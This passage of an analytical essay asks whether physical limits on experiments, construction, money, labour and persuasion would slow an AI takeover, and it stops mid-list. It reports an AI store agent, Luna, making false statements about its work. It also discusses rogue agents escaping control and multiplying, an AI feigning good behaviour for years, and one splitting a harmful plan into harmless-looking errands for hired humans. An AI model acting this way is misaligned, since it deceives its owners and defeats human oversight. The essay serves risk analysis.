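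Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Yet the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman argue, we would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%.

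We can learn little about superintelligence from the Swedish scores, though. All the people tested think at roughly the same speed, and none can read a million documents before making a decision. Companies may also choose executives for their contacts or confidence, in which case the scores reflect what boards look for rather than how well a far more intelligent executive would perform.

The essay also argues that it is hard to train an AI on long tasks. Reinforcement learning improves an AI by rewarding it when it succeeds, but if each step might lead to a dead end, long tasks will rarely produce a reward. If each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an AI would finish 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. When Barak and Edelman wrote the essay, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it widely to train language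 models on longer tasks, so the difficulty was less of an obstacle than it seemed.

Their main argument depends on people having short-term AIs they can trust. Barak and Edelman say such systems cannot, by design, want to take over the world, although they concede in a footnote that training an AI on short tasks might accidentally give it long-term goals. If the defenders' AIs were secretly helping the superintelligence, the defenders would be worse off than the chess players who had no help. But if the systems are reliable, a superintelligence would have to outperform people aided by AIs that are superhuman engineers, hackers and scientists.

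### Predicting and steering

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the argument about prediction more precise. In a chaotic system like the weather, any error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If errors double every day, and today's error is a thousandth of what would ruin a forecast, the forecast will be useless in about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten days. A superintelligence would have better instruments and equations than people do, but how far ahead it could forecast would grow only with the logarithm of its precision, and quantum physics prevents perfect measurement.

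Parts of the brain can also behave chaotically, although Heninger and Johnson say that nobody knows how much this affects behaviour as a whole. If a superintelligence couldn't predict how someone would react to a message, it would have more trouble controlling that person precisely for a long time. This argument most weakens stories like the one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which an AI confined to a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow.

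But fast reactions or powerful interventions can make up for poor predictions, so an AI might be able to steer people and events without predicting them in detail. Heninger and Johnson's critics often discuss pinball, where tiny differences in the ball's path soon become large ones. Nobody can predict where the ball will be after many bounces, but professional players can keep it in play for days, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *You can't predict a game of pinball*. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable. Another example in the discussion is a fusion reactor, whose control system responds quickly enough to hold a chaotic plasma in place without forecasting its motion far ahead.

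Intelligence can still help when events are unpredictable. Politicians can't predict next year's news, but some respond to it much better than others. As one commenter noted, an AI would only have to outperform humans, not overcome the limits of physics.

However, the pinball player has to see the ball and keep hold of the flippers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that an AI steering a chaotic system must keep intervening, because the system will drift off course once the AI loses contact with it. Other people will also be steering, and if they react faster than the AI, they can cancel its influence with much less intelligence. The same commenter guesses that a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear someone's mind of an AI's manipulation. Another commenter compares an AI that has learned from human text to someone playing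 pinball by telling another person when to press the flippers.

Chaos therefore restricts the kinds of plan an AI could use more than what it could achieve. A plan that relies on predicting a thousand consequences of one clever message is very unlikely to work. A plan that involves watching what happens and making corrections might still work, but the AI would need information, communication and actuators for as long as the plan lasts, and people could try to deny it these.

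### Does intelligence bring power?

Grace questions the common argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent would therefore dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the world. Bob's advantages depend on accumulated discoveries and on living among millions of people who cooperate.

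Intelligence also doesn't seem to bring people much power within a single society. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Intelligence helps, but so do money, allies and a reputation for honesty, and an AI might start with none of these. She knows of no reason to assume that greater intelligence would eventually outweigh every other advantage.

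One answer is that people's abilities may be too similar to show what a much larger difference would do. Grace replies that human abilities vary a lot, and puts the gap between the best and worst chess players at about 2,000 rating points. But an advantage that large is overwhelming in ordinary chess, so her example also shows that intelligence can be decisive when the two sides start with equal resources.

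In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. A chess program that can beat everyone alive has great capability but almost no power. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, not as something like a separate species. On this view, a more capable AI becomes more powerful only when it gets access to things like money, machinery and positions of authority, so people could limit its power without making it less intelligent. This would be difficult if the AI were useful enough, because its owners would have strong reasons to give it that access.

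The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, also doubts that superior intelligence would bring control of everything. He expects a pluralistic economy instead of a "singleton", a single agent that runs the world. An AI seeking takeover in such an economy would have to contend with other AIs as well as people. Their presence would help people only if they didn't cooperate with the AI seeking takeover.

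Comparing one AI with one clever person also ignores how many AIs there could be. Grace observes that the Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with John von Neumann among them. One slightly superhuman AI couldn't replace all those people, but software can be copied. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, has estimated that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies of the first human-level system. Enough copies could do the intellectual work of a whole society, and Grace herself thinks AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing information and working together.

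Copying alone doesn't give an AI physical capabilities, though. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed, and also gives it trillions of robot bodies spread around the world. Without the robots, the example would show that an AI could do an enormous amount of thinking, but not that it could build or defend anything.

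### Small forces that won

Some conquerors have succeeded from a weak starting position. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described three in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the Indian Ocean's most important ports for Portugal in less than a decade. Kokotajlo argues that the three men had only modest advantages in technology and cunning, and knew little about the places they attacked. If so, an AI might not need an enormous advantage either.

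Historians can object that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor along with a large part of the population. An epidemic had probably also killed an Inca emperor, whose sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, because the peoples of the Indian Ocean already lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. But he took ports and trade routes, which was much easier than conquering the inland empires would have been.

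Cortés also had tens of thousands of allied warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities, so his 500 men were a small part of the army that defeated the Aztecs. Pessimists can reasonably answer that this supports their case, because an AI could also exploit human rivalries. Cortés's allies had their own aims and didn't expect to end up under Spanish rule. People might help an AI for equally ordinary reasons, without intending to put it in charge.

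These allies also saved Cortés from failure. He lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and he recovered because Tlaxcala took him in. Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to include expeditions like his.

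## How much time do experiments, construction and production impose?

Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztecs, but he arrived with ships, steel and gunpowder that other people had already invented. In many stories about superintelligence, the AI first has to create its weapons, such as microscopic factories or an army of robots. Creating them takes experiments, construction and production as well as thought, and thinking faster doesn't make cells divide or concrete set sooner.

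### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list such obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that AI could do. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei argues, extra intelligence achieves little once something else is in short supply. He suggests five things that could hold it back:

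- the speed of the outside world, because cells, animals, machinery and people work at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones;
- data, because particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than their accelerators can test;
- complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits;
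- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation requires.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time and considers only the physical laws absolute. For example, an AI might invent a test-tube method that replaces experiments on live animals, or speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei's list doesn't fully apply to a hostile AI, because he was writing about one that respects the law and tries not to hurt anyone. A hostile AI wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval or spend years proving that its product was safe, so it would escape much of the fourth limit. But it would probably have to work in secret, which has its own drawbacks. The other four limits apply whatever the AI's goals are.

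A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to picture AIs that resemble the best human researchers but run 100 times faster. The commenter saw no argument that progress would stop there, and expected AIs that are radically smarter as well as faster. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he expects factors other than intelligence to limit what this achieves. The two disagree about how much of the delay an AI could avoid by being smarter, not just faster.

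In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about risks, Amodei repeats that the response time of the physical world may limit a powerful AI. But he still thinks the AIs in his example would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. They would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing machines or speed up research on robots. On jobs, he says the need for physical labour may give people some time, but worries that it won't be much.

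### Waiting and thinking

A simple formula separates the part of a project that faster thought shortens from the part it leaves alone:

total time = physical waiting + (thinking time ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a project takes people ten years, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments and construction. The table shows how long the project would take an AI that thinks faster, first with the same waiting time and then with half as much because the AI designs better experiments.

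| Speed of thought | Four years of waiting | Two years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 8 years |
| 10 times human | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times human | 4.06 years | 2.06 years |
| 1,000 times human | 4.006 years | 2.006 years |

As an AI thinks faster, waiting soon becomes the main limit on how quickly it can finish the project. Going from 100 to 1,000 times human thinking speed would save it less than three weeks, while cutting the waiting by a tenth would save almost five months. To finish in one year, ten times faster than people, it would have to eliminate more than three-quarters of the waiting.

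The numbers are invented, and the true ones are hard to infer from how long past discoveries took. For example, biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but according to Amodei it took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Much of that time counts as thinking time in the formula, because people lacked the idea. He believes that many important discoveries could have come years earlier, and that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

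The formula also leaves out the overlap between thinking and experiments. Researchers do some of their thinking about the next experiment while the current one is running, so doing that thinking faster wouldn't save any time.

### What can shorten the waiting?

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the time they take. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate materials has a property the AI needs, and that each test takes a month. Testing the candidates one at a time would take about 42 years on average. If the AI could test mixtures of many candidates, it could eliminate half of those remaining with each test and finish in ten months.

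With ten laboratories, it could find the right candidate in a single month. It would number the candidates in binary, as strings of ten ones and zeros. The first laboratory would test a mixture of all the candidates with a one in the first position, the second a mixture of those with a one in the second position, and so on. Together, the ten results would give the right candidate's number. However intelligent it was, it couldn't finish sooner unless it found a quicker test or a way to do without one. Real experiments are also much messier. Mixtures react, results are ambiguous, and researchers often don't know which thousand candidates to consider.

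Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. But adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because they increasingly duplicate one another's work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conservatively estimate that 100 times as much research effort in a year would make research only about 30 times faster.

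Simulation can eliminate the wait for experiments when people know the underlying rules well and have enough computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had determined, and it mostly predicts a protein's final shape. Experiments still reveal other properties that matter for drug design. Simulations are least reliable where nobody has taken measurements, which is often where an AI inventing a new technology would be working.

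Some experiments have no obvious faster substitute. Amodei says that growing cells or running a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. If a project needs several of these steps and each depends on the one before, extra laboratories won't shorten it much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that serial experiments and equipment shortages would slow research, but they still expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which leaves a lot of room for delays that the calculation omits. They also point out that the overall rate of progress is an average across many fields, so rapid advances in mathematics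 and computer science can offset slower ones in drug development.

This last argument works for a whole civilisation but not for a single plan. An AI that needs a particular technology gets no benefit from faster progress in another field, and one slow component can delay the whole plan. But the AI can choose its plan, and would presumably favour one whose components are quick to develop.

### Who does the laboratory work?

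Amodei expects AIs to design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or by instructing people, as a professor does with graduate students. In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested something like the second method with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models. On the trial's main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the others.

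If the groups were about the same size, that is four successes against five, too few to show much about the size of any effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of working without AI to six in favour of using it, so AI help might have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

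Nearly everyone failed in both groups, which suggests that good instructions don't quickly turn a beginner into a competent technician. This would slow an AI that had to rely on beginners. The result is much weaker evidence about an AI that could hire experienced staff, who already have the practical skill and would need only instructions.

A laboratory in which an AI controlled the robots would not need to train people, and would save the time researchers spend sleeping, analysing results and deciding what to try next. Suppose each round of an experiment takes two weeks, including five days for the cells to grow. An AI that cut everything else to a few hours would finish nearly three times as many rounds in a year. Making the AI faster still would then make almost no difference, because cell growth would take up nearly all of each round.

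### Nanotechnology as a test case

The argument over Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario is largely about how much of this waiting a superintelligence could avoid. The idea behind the scenario comes from Eric Drexler, who in the 1980s and 1990s championed machines that would build materials molecule by molecule, using tiny versions of an ordinary factory's belts, gears and manipulators. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop the idea, describes the goal as a factory that might fit on a desk and would turn simple chemicals such as natural gas into products with every atom in its intended place. Such a factory could also make another factory.

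A comment on titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) quotes an early version of Yudkowsky's scenario. In it, the AI works out how to design proteins, orders some by email and uses them to make a crude machine. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has Drexler's technology. Yudkowsky presents this as the fastest route to power he can think of, because the AI avoids slowly earning money and buying things. But each stage provides the tools for the next, so the AI couldn't do them all at once.

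Production would take very little time once the first self-copying machine existed. If that machine weighed about a trillionth of a gram, as a bacterium does, 60 doublings would produce a tonne of machines. That would take two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day. Almost all of the delay would therefore come from the research needed to make the first machine.

titotal, whose handicap games against Stockfish show the value of a missing queen, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, though not a specialist in Drexler's machines. His investigation follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s under Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They planned to use diamond-like carbon structures, because few other materials are strong and stiff enough. Their plan had four steps:

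1. show that a tool can build diamond by placing atoms mechanically;
2. assemble complex structures this way under a program's control;
3. do it in many places at once;
4. use the result to build a factory that can copy itself.

They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and sell working factories by 2030. But as far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or based on computer simulation. The papers seemed competent to him, but the engineering problems are extreme, partly because forces behave differently at such small scales and nobody has experience manufacturing at them. He thinks some of the problems may be impossible to solve in practice.

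The missed deadline isn't strong evidence about how long a superintelligence would need, because few people worked on the project and, as titotal acknowledges, it had less money than its founders wanted. A commenter complained that the post examines what human researchers might achieve soon, so it barely addresses a far more capable AI. titotal replied that he was investigating one method of killing people, not trying to refute AI risk as a whole, and asked what could count as evidence against that method, if not the physical difficulty of carrying it out.

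Other commenters argued about the computation required. titotal says that accurate simulations of quantum chemistry can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. One reader answered that weeks or months would be no problem for a patient AI that nobody had noticed. Another argued that an AI might need far more computing power to design nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get it. Better approximations could solve this problem, and a third reader expected even a human-level AI to find some, but somebody would have to check them against real experiments.

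Several people replied that the diamond is unnecessary. Living cells are already microscopic machines that copy themselves, and an intelligent designer might combine biology with materials that evolution never used. The LessWrong post *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that any such machine is unlikely to have a large advantage over natural cells. For example, a machine that tiny couldn't keep one part much hotter than another, so it couldn't melt and shape materials as a 3D printer does. A machine made largely of something rare would struggle to find enough of it to copy itself, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae. These objections rule out some designs, but they aren't a general proof like the one about turning lead into gold.

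No one in the dispute has estimated how many experiments the AI would have to run one after another. At two weeks each, 20 rounds would take about nine months and 200 would take nearly eight years. Yudkowsky's scenario requires 20 rounds or fewer, because the AI gets nearly everything right from theory. Experience with new technology suggests a higher number, but all of that experience comes from people. Since nobody has completed even the first of the Collaboration's four steps, confidence in either figure seems unjustified.

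### How quickly could robots multiply?

One of titotal's readers wondered why self-copying machines would need to be microscopic, since larger ones might be easier to make. Robots that could build more robots, together with the mines, power stations and factories that supply them, would be an example of the larger kind.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but this may not last, because production is still small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting an old car plant can be quicker. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that give a robot's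 joints enough force. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if demand for capable robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They based these figures partly on wartime production. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, despite vast government spending. Drone production can grow faster because small workshops can assemble drones, as they have in Ukraine.

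These estimates assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers an economy that no longer needs human workers. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machinery needed to make a given amount of aluminium. If a set of machines can replace whatever wears out and also produce an equal set within a year, an economy that reinvests everything will double in a year. Using American data for 402 industries and a method devised by John von Neumann, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it remains well under two years.

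Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because a new factory is of little use without workers available to run it. Binder assumes no new technology, so he regards the estimate as conservative. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week. It envisages three phases, in which AIs first direct human workers, then use machines that reproduce without human help, and finally build things atom by atom. The shortest doubling times may therefore depend on atom-by-atom construction, the technology that titotal doubts.

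Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13.3 doublings, so the doubling time makes a great difference.

| Doubling time | Time from 10,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|
| Two years | 27 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| Six months (recent growth in humanoid production) | 6.6 years |
| Three months | 3.3 years |
| One week | 3 months |

A constant doubling time is only a rough guide. Robots could multiply faster than the rest of the economy at first, because existing industry could supply their metal, motors and electricity. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four, but robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The 13 years in the table therefore probably overstates how long a concerted effort would take. But the first factories would still take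 most of a year to build, so it doesn't follow that an AI could reach 100 million robots in months.

An essay in the magazine Nautilus argues that a large robot workforce would take at least decades to build. Robot factories need materials, which somebody must mine and transport, and producing more of one complicated product means producing more of all its components. Planning alone can be slow. The essay cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million on a plan for its next collider. The point about components is correct, but Binder's tables already count the industries that supply other industries, and the economy he models still doubles in a year or two. The essay is more persuasive about the period before full automation, when permits, negotiations and human workers would still limit how fast production could grow.

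People might also do the slow work of construction and production for the AI. In Binder's account, investors put a lot of money into robots because robots are profitable, and countries that refuse fall behind. A hostile AI in such a world wouldn't need to build a secret factory or rush anyone. It could behave well for ten years while its owners built the machines, and the delay would come from ordinary commerce rather than any defence against the AI.

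### Does a delay protect anyone who doesn't use it?

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of discovering the plan or completing a defence that defeats it. They would stop the 4.06-year project about 60% of the time and the 2.06-year project about 37% of the time. Whether they would notice depends on the detection lag. If they had no chance of noticing and were building no general defences, both figures would fall to zero.

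Defenders also have to wait for experiments and construction, and they face human constraints that a hostile AI could ignore. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. They also suggest that, to people whose own thinking hadn't sped up, tenfold faster progress would feel roughly as if the past century's technology had arrived at its actual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Four years would then contain much less useful time than they do now.

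However, waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers might replace it with a newer model, or another AI might act first. One of titotal's commenters suggested that if nanotechnology took years, rival AIs might race to take over and make attempts that would probably fail. This would give an AI a strong reason to prefer a faster, less reliable plan. A delay on the best route can therefore reduce the danger, even when people don't know about it, by pushing the AI towards routes that are less likely to work. The failed attempts might still harm people.

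The greatest weakness of physical time as a constraint is that it slows some routes to catastrophe much more than others. A route that depends on microscopic factories needs research that might take months or decades, and one that depends on 100 million robots needs years of production. But nuclear weapons, computer networks, armies and governments already exist, so an AI that tried to use them would have nothing to invent and little to build. An AI would still need the robots to do without human labour, but it might not need them just to take control. Amodei similarly notes that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met.

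Every route to catastrophe takes time, but slowing one route does not necessarily delay an AI that can switch to a quicker one. Making nanotechnology take 20 years instead of two would hardly delay an AI that had a workable plan using existing technology. Even that plan would depend partly on how fast people act, because an AI that needs their cooperation has to wait while they take days to answer messages and months to trust a stranger.

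## Where would an AI get hands, money and computers?

An AI that used existing weapons, factories and networks could skip years of research and construction, but people own all of these, along with the computers it runs on and any money it would need. Some critics of AI risk think this is a binding constraint, because software can't do anything physical unless somebody gives it the means.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI without a body can still act through software, organisations and the people who follow its advice. But like Narayanan and Kapoor, they distinguish intelligence from power, which also requires resources and the authority to make decisions on someone's behalf. An AI could get these by persuading or paying people, by stealing, or by accepting what people choose to give it.

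### Five checkpoints

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect several versions of the critics' objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and so would want to preserve them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, though mainly because people might misuse AI.)

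Swoboda and colleagues turn these remarks into a formal "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it says, events would have to pass several checkpoints, including these five:

- people build a superintelligent AI, when they could choose not to;
- they give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function;
- they develop a fully automated economy;
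- they give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- they fail to shut it down when it begins to pose a threat.

People could intervene at any of these points, so the argument concludes that they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues find only the first checkpoint promising, because the others come after a superintelligence exists. By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would greatly exceed people at planning, persuasion and nearly everything else. Swoboda and colleagues infer that it could probably make money on the financial markets, sway public opinion, hack into banks and military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down.

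Much of this reply derives an AI's abilities from a definition, but what the AI owns can't be derived that way. Even the best trader needs an account and some capital. Suppose an AI started with $100,000. If it doubled its money every month, it would have about $410 million after a year, but at 10% a month it would have only $314,000. We can't infer from the definition which of these rates a superintelligence could achieve in a market where large trades move prices against the trader. The critics make the opposite mistake when they assume that an AI that starts with nothing will continue to have nothing.

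The first checkpoint depends on people recognising that they are about to build something dangerous and agreeing not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people will do either. New models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined.

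### Hiring people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI that hires a person gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and meeting other people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, makes this fairly easy by letting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. Semafor describes how an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

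It is harder to say how many of the site's advertisements come from AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 advertisements visible on one day in February 2026. Software had posted 99 of them, but a person may have been directing the software. The site labelled 300 of the 303 advertisers as human, including everyone who posted through software, so its labels don't help identify AIs.

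YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, looked again at the end of May and found 779 genuine tasks, almost half of which required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. Two rival sites had one listing combined.

Many people were willing to work. Mehta and Deshkumar counted almost 51,000 applications for the 303 advertisements, at a median price of $25 a worker. But few of the jobs seem to have been done. The site marked 37 advertisements as completed but recorded no worker as having filled 35 of them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other platforms and at later dates before drawing general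 conclusions.

A shop in San Francisco gives better evidence that an AI can manage people. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners of Andon Market gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error.

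Luna could recruit people for ordinary jobs, but its owners supplied the money, premises and legal standing. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay. It has to, because no legal system recognises an AI as a person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) observes. An AI working against its owners would need some other person or company to stand in for it, or workers who didn't ask who was paying them.

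Those workers wouldn't need to know what they were helping with. An AI could divide a harmful project into harmless-looking errands, each done by a different person. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 suspicious advertisements with only one false alarm, but the rules checked the text of each advertisement separately for signs of abuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends checking how separate tasks fit together, which a filter would have to do to catch a divided project.

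An AI employer also has to check work it can't see. Of the tasks YeckehZaare examined, 37% asked for a photograph, 27% for a video and 31% for something that identified the worker. These checks suit errands better than skilled work, because a photograph can show that a parcel has arrived but not whether someone has wired a machine correctly. The more skilled the job, the more an AI would depend on workers who were competent and honest, or on other workers to inspect their work.

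### How persuasive is AI?

Money won't buy everything a hostile AI might want. The AI might need an engineer to ignore a warning or an official to reveal a secret. Most people would refuse a stranger's bribe to do either, but pessimists often assume that a superintelligence could talk them into it.

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, were paid for about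 eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI still moved opinion further than any group of humans did. The table shows how far each group moved it, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
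| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is well established.

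These experiments show that AI is already better than skilled humans at changing a stranger's mind in a single text conversation, but not that it can recruit an accomplice. Giving away part of a small bonus costs almost nothing and breaks no rules, whereas an accomplice might have to risk prison, keep a secret and help for months. The participants had also signed up for a study. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a security guard at a data centre has no reason to spend that long messaging a stranger.

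The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the participants had discussed a policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first. An AI could talk to its recruits every day, which might keep the effect strong, but nobody has tested this.

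The AI apparently won by making more factual claims, whether or not they were true. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Making more claims is a much less mysterious ability than exploiting the oddities of the human mind, as Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do, and it would help less in a short phone call. A more capable AI might find better methods, so this is weak evidence about superintelligence, but the experiments shouldn't count as early signs of mind control.

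An AI could also approach many people and work with the few who agreed. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would help and one in 1,000 would report the approach. An AI that contacted a million people would gain 100 helpers and cause 1,000 reports. Contacting fewer people wouldn't improve the ratio, so the AI would have to choose its targets well or make requests too ordinary to report, such as paid errands.

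### Stealing and copying

An AI could also steal money and computing power through the internet, as criminals already do. Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to find security flaws that nobody else has noticed. But the AI would have to spend stolen money before a bank froze the account, and large purchases usually require proof of identity.

Computing power is the most important thing an AI could steal, because an AI can't run without it and could run more copies with more of it. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, about AI agents that escape human control, acquire resources and multiply. According to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR concluded that the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden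 groups of these agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate test for this threat, and chose to measure more general abilities such as adapting to new circumstances.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does test for it. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, success on tests related to self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. One set of tests, called RepliBench, contains 86 tasks covering four abilities:

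- obtaining money and other resources;
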